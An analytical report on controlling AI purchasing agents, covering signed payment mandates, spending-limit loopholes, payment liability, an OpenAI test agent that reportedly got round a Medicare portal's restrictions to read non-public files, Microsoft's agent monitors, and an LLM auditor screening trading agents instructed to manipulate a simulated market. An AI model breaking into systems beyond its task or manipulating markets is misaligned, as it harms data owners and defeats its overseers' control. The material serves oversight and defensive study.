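1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate names the shoe, the quantity and the shop. The payment mandate sets the $200 cap and names the shop as the only permitted payee.
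2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software and not on a language model, shows her the drafts. She approves them, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them with her cryptographic key. Both mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. In the example they expire after an hour.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a checkout that lists the sneakers at $199.
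4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates, one for this exact cart and one for this exact payment, and signs both with its own key. Each contains a hash of the shop's checkout, which is a code computed from the document that changes if anyone alters it.
5. The credential provider, such as the digital wallet that holds her card, checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandates and starts the payment. Its payment processor then checks the payment mandate as well.
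7. The processor signs a receipt for the payment, and the shop signs one for the order.

The open mandates record what the user intended, the closed checkout mandate records the cart the agent assembled, and the closed payment mandate and its receipt record what the user paid. If the user is present for the purchase, she needs no open mandates because she can approve the finished cart herself.

| | User present | User absent |
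|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | The final cart and price | The limits |
| Who signs the limits | Nobody | The user |
| Who signs the final purchase | The user | The agent |
| What the shop and wallet check | The user's signature on this purchase | Both signatures, and whether the purchase is within the limits |

When the user is present, under AP2 the screen shows the checkout details that the shop signed. This fixes a weakness in Pan and colleagues' negotiation games, where users had to rely on the agent's account of an offer.

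When the user is absent, she sees only the limits the agent drafted. If she asked for sneakers at around $150 and the agent wrote $200, she has to notice the difference on the screen. In AP2's sample data, the agent signs only 13 seconds after the open payment mandate is signed, so she would have little time to reconsider. A shop that isn't sure it can meet her request can send the purchase back to her for approval, but it doesn't have to do so just because the price looks high.

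The checks are also not necessarily independent, because AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows one company to act as agent provider, wallet, shop and processor at once. In one variant, the agent provider signs the mandates with its own key instead of the user's, so the shop has to trust the provider's claim that the user agreed.

### What a valid mandate proves

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, so they treat every AI agent as a potential attacker. The specification requires ordinary code to carry out the checks, like a very simple policing agent. Forged board papers removed Seymour Cash, but a forged mandate would fail because the forger doesn't have the user's key, and persuasion wouldn't change the result.

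In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show that the user approved certain limits, that the shop offered this cart at this price, and that the purchase stayed within the limits. A bank or a court would otherwise have to reconstruct this from chat logs.

None of this shows that the purchase was a good one. If the user had permitted two shops and the other sold the same sneakers for $150, the $199 purchase would still pass. It would also pass if she already owned a pair, like the man in Project Deal with two snowboards. BIAN's *Agent Governance Protocol*, a rival design, criticises AP2 for keeping no record of the reasoning behind a purchase. The criticism uses AP2's older terms, and it is too harsh in saying that a dispute would have no evidence, because the open mandates now carry the user's limits. But a firm that wants to know why its agent chose one supplier over another still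 needs a separate audit trail.

Researchers have misled agents while their signatures remained valid. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, warns that the protocol can inherit weaknesses from the messaging and tool software beneath it. The only assurance in AP2's documentation is that the limits will bound the damage when an agent chooses badly. That damage is at most $200 in the sneaker purchase, but for a manufacturer it depends on how well the company sets its limits.

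### Owing $48,000 under a $500 cap

Suppose the bearings manufacturer caps each payment at $500. Its agent then signs ten twelve-month contracts for maintenance, software and other services, each at $400 a month. Every payment is within the cap, but the firm owes 10 × 12 × $400 = $48,000.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets a user limit the amount of each payment, the payees, the accounts, the dates, how often the agent may pay, and the total it may spend. The checkout mandate can restrict the shops and the items. None of the standard limits covers the length of a contract or the total the buyer has promised to pay, though developers can define new limits.

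The table shows what happens if the manufacturer adds one more rule to its $500 cap, assuming each supplier collects the first month's payment when the agent signs.

| Added rule | Contracts that go through | Total owed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $48,000 |
| No more than $2,000 in total payments | 5 | $24,000 |
| No contract longer than three months | 10, if suppliers offer shorter ones | $12,000 |
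| No more than two contracts per supplier, all ten from one supplier | 2 | $9,600 |
| No more than two contracts per supplier, ten different suppliers | 10 | $48,000 |
| No more than $10,000 in total commitments | 2 | $9,600 |

The cumulative budget gives limited protection because it counts only payments, not commitments. It blocks the sixth contract's first payment, but the agent has already signed five. In the second month the mandate blocks payment to all five suppliers, and the firm still owes them $22,000. A budget for commitments avoids this by counting each contract's full $4,800 as soon as the agent signs.

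*Provable Authority* (2026) describes an agent that pays a routine $3,800 invoice on its own but has to send a $50,000 proposal from a new vendor to a person for approval. That approval covers only the one deal and leaves the agent's standing authority unchanged. But a limit on the value of each contract wouldn't be enough by itself. A firm that relied only on a $5,000 limit would let through ten contracts worth $4,800 each.

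The limit on contract length would work only if the supplier's signed checkout stated the term in a form that software can read, and AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout to other standards. The supplier also checks the checkout mandate, so it would be enforcing a rule that makes it lose the sale. The signed record would at least let the manufacturer prove afterwards that the supplier had ignored the limit.

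A limit on how much an agent can spend with any one supplier only restrains an agent that favours one supplier. The limit is still worth having, because a firm that buys everything from one company is in trouble if that company fails, but it can't substitute for a limit on total spending.

### Who keeps the running total

A program can check a $500 cap on each payment by looking at that payment alone, but checking a budget requires a record of all earlier payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, warns that rules for individual transactions miss spending that an agent repeats, splits up or times to avoid them.

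*AIP* (2026) proposes a format for passing authority between agents that limits the budget of each grant, but the software that checks the grants doesn't track total spending. If a buying agent with $500 gave ten subagents $500 each, all ten grants could pass unless another program kept a total. *AESP* (2026) describes a stricter design that reserves each subagent's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and also charges the subagent's spending to the parent. The ten subagents would then share $500. Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't cover one shopping agent delegating to another.

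New suppliers can create the same problem. The payment firm Dakota explains in its documentation that without an overall ceiling, each payee has its own budget, so adding a payee raises what the agent can spend. A manufacturer that allowed $500 a month per supplier would have permitted the ten contracts in the example if each came from a different supplier. Dakota therefore refuses to add a payee unless the rule also has an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments.

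A firm may also set a budget that nobody enforces. Farigate, a small vendor whose software checks AP2 mandates, records the budget and the limit on repeat payments as evidence, but its documentation lists enforcement as future work. Even an enforced AP2 budget covers only one mandate, so a firm whose 200 agents each hold a mandate with a $2,000 budget has authorised $400,000 in total.

A limit on the number of payments can reduce losses that a limit on the amount of money would allow. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payer with four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves an alternative recipient for each payout but allows only one switch, and then decides to switch the 12-unit payout. Suppose the payment service can't yet verify this decision when the payouts are due. An agent under an attacker's control can then send payments with valid signatures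 to the wrong recipients, starting with the 12 units, which it pays to the old recipient. If the rule caps switched payouts at 12 units in total, the agent can also switch all three small payouts, so 24 units go to the wrong recipients. If the rule allows one switch of any size, the agent can switch only one small payout, so 16 units go to the wrong recipients.

Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule could do better than 16 without blocking a plan the payer had approved, because the service can't distinguish an outdated plan from the current one. The advantage over a money cap was about 16–17% in one set of test batches and under 3% in another.

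Several harms would remain even with a perfect running total. If the manufacturer's agent sends the production forecast to ten suppliers when asking for quotes, all ten have it, even if a commitment budget later blocks eight of the contracts. AP2 hides the parts of a mandate that a shop doesn't need, but it doesn't restrict what the agent writes while negotiating. A limit on supplier concentration could expose the forecast to more companies, because the agent has to approach more of them. The agent could also pay $400 for a service available at $300, or accept an exclusivity clause that costs nothing in the first month. An auditor would have to judge a series of actions together to notice that ten small contracts form one bad plan.

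### Payments between programs, and the card networks

An agent that buys data or computing time may make thousands of payments of a few cents each. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, developed x402 for this kind of purchase. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a vendor's blog, describes how a program can use it to pay a server without either having an account with the other. The program requests something, such as a page of market data. The server replies with code 402, the web's long-unused signal for "payment required", and payment instructions. The program signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats the request. A service called a facilitator verifies the payment for the server, which then delivers the data.

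The basic exchange proves that somebody paid, but it does not check what the agent's owner wanted. The owner has to set limits elsewhere, for example by keeping only $50 in the agent's wallet. AP2 can supply the missing authorisation. Its documentation includes a sample purchase that uses an AP2 mandate and pays through x402.

In April, Genfinity (2026) reported that the x402 project's own dashboard showed over 75 million transactions worth $24.24 million in 30 days, between more than 94,000 buyers and 22,000 sellers. The average payment was about 32 cents. At that size, a $500 cap per payment would do almost nothing to limit total spending, because 10,000 payments would total $3,200 without any of them coming close to the cap.

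These adoption figures may be unreliable. LCX (2026) gave almost identical monthly totals in July, when the x402 Foundation began operating under the Linux Foundation (2026), so at least one report may have used old data. Genfinity also mentions 156,000 transactions a week, which is inconsistent with 75 million a month unless it measures something else. Many of the transactions may not be purchases. Forkast's *The x402 Foundation Activated a 27-Year-Old Internet Code* cites an analysis by the data firm Artemis, which found that more than 95% of x402's activity was signalling between programs, not trade between a buyer and a seller.

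Visa and Mastercard can enforce their rules more strongly because they can fine companies that break them. A legal alert on Mondaq describes both networks' new rules or guidance for agent payments. Visa requires a company that offers such payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it, and keep records of each transaction. This resembles AP2's division of work, except that a registered company is responsible.

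The law firm FBT Gibbons expects private network rules to determine how agent payments and disputes work long before courts or legislatures do. Suresh, who leads work on agent purchases at the payment processor Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that Visa, Mastercard and American Express all have frameworks for agents, but that who bears the loss in a dispute remains largely undecided.

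### Who bears the loss in the United States

Suppose a consumer tells an agent to spend no more than $200 on sneakers, and the agent buys a pair for $900. She has given it her payment details but no signed mandate, so nothing stops the purchase. Her position depends on how the agent paid.

If the agent used the consumer's debit card, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, apply. They limit her losses from unauthorised transfers, typically to $500 or less if she notifies the bank in time, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). But under the official text on eCFR, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if she gave the person making it the means of access to her account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines the means of access to include cards, PINs and anything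 else a consumer can use to start a transfer. On Mondaq's reading, a payment is therefore authorised even when the agent exceeds what the consumer intended, and she bears the $900.

An AI agent may not be a "person" under Regulation E, which defines the word as a human being or an organisation in Lexaris's copy of the text. The payment-dispute firm Chargeflow found no rule or guidance on AI agents from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agent payments.

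Arguing that the exclusion doesn't cover software may not help the consumer, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer started it. If software isn't a person, a court might decide that she made the purchase herself, using the agent as a tool. If the agent's provider is the person who started the transfer, the exclusion seems to apply again because she gave that company the means of access. Either way, the text appears to leave her with the loss unless she had already withdrawn the agent's permission.

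She would be better off with a credit card. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z treat a charge as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's conduct leads others to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her, and Mondaq considers that broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions. But she can dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, so shops have reason to want a signed checkout mandate. UCP, the shopping protocol designed to work with AP2, describes the checkout mandate as protecting the business and the payment mandate as protecting the funds.

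Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs wire transfers and commercial payment orders, and every state has adopted it in nearly the same form. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment, even an unauthorised one. If a manufacturer agreed to use signed mandates as this procedure, a valid signature might therefore protect the bank more than the manufacturer.

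Payment law would settle only part of the $48,000 example. After the first month, the manufacturer has paid $4,000. Contract and agency law determine whether the ten contracts bind it to pay the other $44,000.

The manufacturer might then turn to the company that supplied the agent. None of these statutes resolves a dispute between user and provider, so Mondaq expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A provider that follows Visa's rules may avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it. Mondaq gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit its user set but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She could say that a usable ticket was an obvious condition, the provider could reply that she never chose it, and the mandate would be consistent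 with both accounts of what she signed.

Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that records will often decide who wins a dispute. Chargeflow reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point in September 2026, when he said that audit trails show what really happened. It also reports that he opposed new laws for AI agents at this stage and warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. Rather than wait for the courts, major banks are moving to keep agents out of customers' accounts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

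### The United Kingdom's authentication rules

Even when an agent follows its instructions, UK law may not allow it to make the payment. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that payment firms must verify the payer with at least two independent elements, such as a password and a fingerprint, and must make the payer aware of the amount and the recipient. An AP2 purchase could easily meet these requirements when the user is present. When she is absent, she knows only that the sneakers will cost no more than $200, and it's unclear whether knowing the maximum counts as knowing the amount.

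Solicitors Journal suggests several ways for agents to comply. A customer could authenticate once, and the agent could reuse the resulting token for later payments. She could also authorise the agent when she signs up, or use an existing exemption for recipients she has marked as trusted. The exemption would be convenient for routine orders, but it removes the authentication step at which she might notice that her agent had signed another twelve-month contract with the same supplier.

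## The Medicare portal breach and products that supervise agents' data access

A signed mandate limits an agent's spending, but an agent can do harm without spending anything. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and read unpublished files. OpenAI didn't notice for almost eight weeks, then took another month to tell the agency.

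### From a research question to a break-in

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got around the restrictions on Services Australia's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

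The non-public data included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or other personal information. It said its models "took actions we did not intend".

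| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, 4–5 a.m. (June 18 in the US) | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
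| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the break-in |

TechRadar puts the delay between the break-in, by its US date, and the email at 84 days. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in for the first 54 days. OpenAI said it spent the other 30 "validating and investigating the facts".

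In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the break-in should not have happened and that the company's response had fallen short, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. He said this change allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government within 48 hours of another case of improper access.

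OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they can currently choose whether to report such incidents and would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On November 10 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review. He plans to introduce a law in 2027 and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. The review's recommendation on reporting is more tentative than his announcement. It is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review creates no new duty and sets no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

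OpenAI will probably face no penalty for the break-in. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says the agent broke no current law, but that is an assumption, because the police have not investigated. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about whether it broke the law.

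### What OpenAI and Services Australia could still control

The bearings manufacturer in the earlier examples risks losing control of an agent it chose to use, but Services Australia lost control of its files without having delegated anything to OpenAI's agent.

Services Australia had decided which files the public could read, and the agent opened others. OpenAI had chosen the research question and let the agent use the internet, but says it never intended the break-in. If so, nobody at either organisation decided that the agent should open those files.

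OpenAI could have seen the break-in from the first day, since its records contained the evidence that the August review found. The company had an audit trail but didn't read this part of it for 54 days. Services Australia seems to have learned of the break-in only from OpenAI's email.

OpenAI could presumably have stopped the agent at any time if anyone had known there was a reason to. Services Australia had only the portal's own security, which failed. The new alarm gives OpenAI a chance to act sooner, but in the New South Wales case Kwon claimed only a faster warning about an access that had already happened.

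Services Australia could repair the weakness in its portal but didn't know about it until September. For almost three months, anyone else who found it could have used it too. HeadTopics reports that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said the time between someone detecting a weakness and someone exploiting it has fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If he is right, an agency that checks its inbox once a day may learn of a weakness too late.

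### Why nobody can refund a leaked file

If a manufacturer's buying agent pays the wrong supplier $500, the supplier can undo the mistake by sending back the same amount. Returning a production forecast sent by mistake doesn't undo the disclosure, because the supplier still knows what was in it.

A leak is also harder to notice than a payment, because a payment lowers the account balance while copying a file leaves the original in place.

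Deleting copied data is the closest equivalent to refunding a purchase. OpenAI could delete everything its agent copied from the portal, but Services Australia couldn't confirm the deletion by inspecting its own systems. In general, the contents of a leaked file may survive in backups, activity logs or another agent's summary.

A leaked password stops working once its owner changes it, and a leaked forecast for March is of little use in April. But a patient can't change a diagnosis, and it may stay sensitive for life. The Medicare files contained aggregate figures, so the harm was probably small, but if the agent had taken patient records, no later correction could have made them private again.

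A court can award compensation, but the victim has to show what the leak cost. Suppose a supplier reads in a leaked forecast that the manufacturer will run out of bearings in March, and raises its quote by 6%. The manufacturer would have to prove what the supplier would have charged if it hadn't seen the forecast.

### How access spreads when agents delegate

Agents can also spread data without breaking into anything. An agent that delegates a task may pass on a document, or a credential (a password or digital key) that gives access to a whole store of documents.

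Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent has a login to a folder that holds the bearings order, the delivery schedule and the production forecast.

1. The buying agent hires a freight company's agent to arrange delivery, and gives it the login so that it can read the schedule.
2. The freight agent needs customs paperwork, so it passes the login to a customs broker's agent.
3. The customs agent opens the folder and sends all three documents to an outside translation agent.

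| After step | Agents with the login | Agents with a copy of the forecast | What the manufacturer's records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buying, freight | Buying | The buying agent contacted the freight agent |
| 2 | Buying, freight, customs | Buying | Nothing new |
| 3 | Buying, freight, customs | Buying, customs, translation | The buying agent opened the folder |

The last entry is wrong because the customs agent opened the folder using the buying agent's login. The manufacturer thinks only its own agent has the forecast, but two other companies' agents have it too. The manufacturer may never have heard of the translation company. Changing the login would lock out the freight and customs agents, but the translation agent would keep its copy.

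The number of agents holding a document can grow quickly. If every agent that receives it passes it to three more, then after three steps 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 other agents have it.

Narrow, expiring permissions limit this spread. Suppose the buying agent gives the freight agent a permission that opens only the delivery schedule, not the forecast in the folder, works only for that agent and ends after an hour. The customs agent can't use it, so the freight agent has to request another permission, and the manufacturer learns that a customs broker is involved. The time limit matters because a login that lasted 90 days would also open every new forecast the manufacturer saved in the folder in that time.

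These limits restrict which documents the freight agent can leak and how long it has to leak them. They do not stop it from copying the schedule into a message, and they cannot retrieve the copy afterward. A firm whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day would also need software to issue the permissions.

### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft announced software for this purpose on October 19, 2026. Its Dynamic Permissions feature gives an agent only the authority it needs for an approved task, and only for as long as the task requires, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). The agent can't obtain authority its user lacks. Each agent also has its own identity, so a firm can tell an agent's actions from an employee's. In the freight example, separate identities would prevent the mistaken entry in the records if the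 manufacturer's system also recognised other companies' agents.

At the same time, Microsoft announced "Guardian Agents", which are supervisory agents within Project Perception, a security system it introduced in July. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* describes the system as consisting of red-team agents that look for weaknesses, blue-team agents that investigate risks and green-team agents that fix problems. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview*, customers must determine which actions need approval and how narrow each agent's permissions should be.

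Guardian Agents use information about identities, data, devices, networks, cloud services and the software environment where each agent runs. A related feature, Dynamic Agent Risk, assesses what an agent can reach, how much harm it could do and whether its actions are drifting from what its user or the organisation intended. It updates this assessment as the agent works.

If the risk rises, the system can block an agent from changing files while still letting it read them. It can also narrow the data the agent can reach, restrict its network connections, withdraw temporary access, require human approval or stop the agent. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent that processes expense claims. If the agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts something unrelated to its job, the system could remove its power to approve expenses but still let it review them.

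Guardian Agents can act as audit agents, which recommend such measures, or as policing agents, which apply them. People set the security policies and approval conditions and still take the lead on important decisions, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026).

| Question | What settles it, on Microsoft's account | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the agent never allowed to do? | Policies that people set | Yes |
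| Which actions need a person's approval? | Conditions that people set | Yes |
| Is the agent straying from its task? | Dynamic Agent Risk | No |
| Why did the risk change, and what would contain it? | Guardian Agents | No |
| What carries out the restriction? | Controls outside the agent's own model | Yes |

In a post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, Microsoft vice president Nadim Abdo explains why the controls are outside the model: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." Such controls would address the weakness that allowed the AI manager in Project Vend to be removed with forged documents.

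Fixed rules still leave a lot to judgement. The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* lists the risk assessment and the supervising agents among Microsoft's "deterministic controls", a term that normally means rules that give the same result every time. Software may always block an action once the risk is rated high, but it will let the action through if the rating wrongly stays low. Only the limits that apply at every level of risk don't depend on that assessment.

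Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, says that frontier models "cannot be trusted" wherever they come from. Guardian Agents are AI agents too, so the same doubt applies to them. Microsoft's answer is to surround AI systems with fixed controls and independent evidence. That is a good reason to trust the fixed limits, but a weaker reason to trust a Guardian Agent's judgement. A Guardian Agent could also make the same errors as the agent it supervises. Project Perception selects its models for quality, reliability, speed and cost, according to TechRepublic. None of those criteria ensures that the supervisor's model has different weaknesses from the model it supervises.

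The system might have helped OpenAI, because it is meant to detect the sort of drift in which an agent is refused a request and then moves on to another agency's server. It would have been less useful to Services Australia, which needed to keep out an outside agent rather than supervise its own.

Microsoft makes all of these claims about its own product. Help Net Security and TechRadar describe the features without reporting how many harmful actions the system misses or how many legitimate ones it blocks. A useful independent test would hide malicious instructions in documents that agents must read. The testers would count how often the system stopped the agent before any data left, and how often it interrupted normal work. They could also count cases where the system detected a harmful payment too late but the firm recovered the money, though they should count late detection of a leaked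 file as a miss.

Microsoft also has a commercial interest in persuading firms that they need a separate supervisor. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) reports that a TechCrunch writer called the company's approach self-serving, since Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models and sells security tools. The argument for an outside check may still be right. Nvidia has also launched a platform that isolates agents and can stop them through hardware, backed by more than 100 companies, including Microsoft.

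### What monitoring costs

In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that firms need to monitor AI agents because they can't predict every failure. They cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March before anyone caught it. They also report that the share of agents' tools that can take actions, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

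But the necessary infrastructure isn't mature yet. Srikumar and Nguyen imagine a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every reasoning step, tool use and message between agents would be too expensive to be practical, and the records would be scattered among companies that don't share them. The manufacturer in the freight example would have the same problem, because the entry that would reveal the translation agent is in the customs broker's log.

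Checking the records in real time also takes computing power. Anthropic's system for detecting policy violations in its models' output originally added 23% to computing costs. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. For example, if the light check adds 0.5% and the heavier one adds 23% wherever it runs, using the heavier one on 2% of the traffic brings the total to 0.5 + 0.02 × 23 = 0.96%. But the heavier check never examines the other 98%, so it can't catch leaks there that the light check misses.

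People still have to judge what the system flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in security operations centres suffer from burnout, and that many of the thousands of alerts they receive each day are false alarms. Reviewing an agent's decision about a bank client also requires knowledge of banking, so the bank couldn't simply pass the alerts to its security team.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents according to the harm they could do. An agent that summarises meetings would get less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications. This seems sensible, but a firm has to judge the risk by what the agent can reach as well as by its task. For example, OpenAI's agent was looking up statistics, a task that sounds harmless.

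### Logs that contain the secrets

Monitoring also creates a privacy problem. To judge whether a buying agent should have sent a production forecast to a supplier, a supervisor may need to read the forecast. If the log keeps a copy, the forecast is stored in one more place. A log that covers every agent in a company might bring together forecasts, salaries, customer complaints and legal advice that the company had deliberately kept apart. It would also record what employees asked their agents to do. Anyone who broke into the log, or any supervisory agent that misused it, could reach all of this at once.

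Deleting logs quickly would reduce the danger, but it could also leave a firm unable to investigate a breach it discovers late. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in 54 days after it happened, so its review would have come too late if it had kept its detailed records for only 30 days. Anthropic also needed old records to search for similar break-ins by its own models. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no such cases on Australian sites, according to Infobae.

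As a compromise, the manufacturer could delete the text of messages after a week but keep records for a year of which agent opened which file, when, and where it sent data. It could also store a hash of each sensitive document, the kind of code AP2 uses to detect altered checkouts. A supervisor could then recognise an exact copy of the forecast without having the forecast itself, but it would miss a copy if an agent had changed even one word.

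Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common format for agent logs, with rules built in from the start about what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it. The manufacturer and the customs broker could then compare records more easily, but each would still have to decide how much to show the other.

### Restricting agents beforehand

A firm can avoid some of these costs by giving its agents less access. An agent can't leak a forecast it could never open, so nobody has to check the logs for that leak. Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's security chief, wrote in November 2025 that no agent's privileges should "exceed its role and purpose", and that every agent should have an identity and an accountable owner, according to IDM's *Microsoft Security Chief Warns of AI 'Double Agent'*.

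Srikumar and Nguyen accept that such limits matter but argue that they prevent only failures somebody has foreseen. Limits can also make an agent useless. A buying agent that can't see the delivery schedule can't tell a supplier when the factory needs the bearings. The manufacturer can still share the schedule and withhold the forecast, which barely hinders the agent and protects the information the company would least want leaked. Monitoring is then most useful for documents the agent needs but might misuse.

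A list of permitted websites might not have prevented the Medicare breach. The portal was a sensible place to look for figures on medicine spending, so it would probably have been on the list. OpenAI could instead have given the agent saved copies of public web pages, which would have kept it away from the live server. But the company would then have learned less about how the agent behaves on the open internet, including whether it might carry on after a refusal.

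## An automated auditor that checks trades before they are made

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching its records weeks afterwards. An automated auditor acts earlier, intercepting each action an agent proposes and deciding whether to allow it. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) placed such an auditor between ten trading agents and a simulated exchange. The auditor blocked about 500 requests, including four successive attempts by one agent to sell a token it had created. It allowed the next attempt, and by the end of that round the agent's entire holding was gone.

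### Ten agents, some with orders to cheat

No real money changed hands on the exchange. Agents could trade three established cryptocurrencies, whose prices followed historical records whatever the agents did. They could also issue their own tokens, whose prices depended on what the agents bought and sold. Agents could send each other public and private messages.

All ten agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two models in Project Deal. They started with $1.25 million in simulated capital between them. A "whale" (slang for a very large investor) and a market maker, which offers both to buy and to sell, had $500,000 each. Three retail traders had $10,000 each. The other five were a promoter, an insider, an arbitrageur, a short seller and a trader that tried to profit from other traders' forced sales.

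Li and colleagues told the whale to launch a token, recruit the promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit, and they told the retail traders to rely on confident messages. The experiment therefore tests how an auditor handles agents that already have orders to cheat, and it can't show whether agents invent fraud unprompted.

There were eight runs, four with the auditor and four without. In each group of four, two runs used a period of rising prices and two used a period of falling prices. Each run lasted 72 rounds, and each agent took one turn per round.

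### What the auditor could see

1. An agent proposes one or more financial actions and writes any messages it wants to send.
2. The software gives the auditor the proposed actions, the agent's name, a limited memory and up to five messages the same agent has already sent. It adds hints from ten rules, such as one for excessive borrowing and one for coordinated trading.
3. The auditor, a language model, names the type of misconduct it suspects, or none, and gives a verdict.
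4. "Allow" lets the action continue. "Flag" records a suspicion but also lets it continue. "Block" stops it before it reaches the exchange.

Agents sent messages without any check, and the auditor did not see other agents' messages, even those addressed to the agent under review. It could see the whale selling, for example, but not the promoter telling everyone to buy. It also did not know the reviewed agent's role or current reasoning.

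### What it blocked

The auditor ruled on 5,435 requests across the four runs that included it. It suspected misconduct in 2,878 of them, of which it allowed 266, flagged 2,109 and blocked 503. The blocked requests were 17.5% of those it suspected and 9% of all requests.

| Suspected misconduct | Requests | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump (talking up an asset, then selling it to those who believed the talk) | 452 | 207 | 45.8% |
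| Draining the money available to other sellers of a token | 509 | 138 | 27.1% |
| Deceptive messages | 156 | 20 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | 961 | 108 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) | 745 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing | 41 | 0 | 0% |
| Front-running (trading ahead of an order one knows is coming) | 14 | 0 | 0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the differences to how much a single request reveals. A token's creator selling its whole stake looks suspicious by itself, but coordination can be detected only by comparing several agents' messages and trades.

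These figures don't measure the auditor's accuracy. The same auditor named the misconduct and chose the verdict, and nobody independently sorted the 5,435 requests into legitimate and illegitimate ones, so there is no count of the violations it missed or the legitimate trades it stopped. Two of the researchers screened all 576 rounds for relevant evidence and agreed on 563, but they did not grade the auditor's verdicts.

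The auditor may have helped. In the rising market, the whale gained 5% and 9% in the two runs with an auditor, and 28% and 65% in the two without. The market maker gained 6% and 11% with an auditor, and lost 16% and 34% without one. Li and colleagues draw no causal conclusion, because they scored the agents at different moments within each round. The sample is also very small, with only two runs of each kind.

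The auditor's statistics would have given an owner a poor guide to safety. In the two falling-market runs, the share of requests it flagged or blocked fell from 49% and 59% early on to 19% and 23% near the end. This drop was not good evidence that the agents were behaving better, because every agent had to make at least one request per round and many had fallen back on collecting fees, which made up 72% and 61% of requests by then.

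### Four blocks, then a flag

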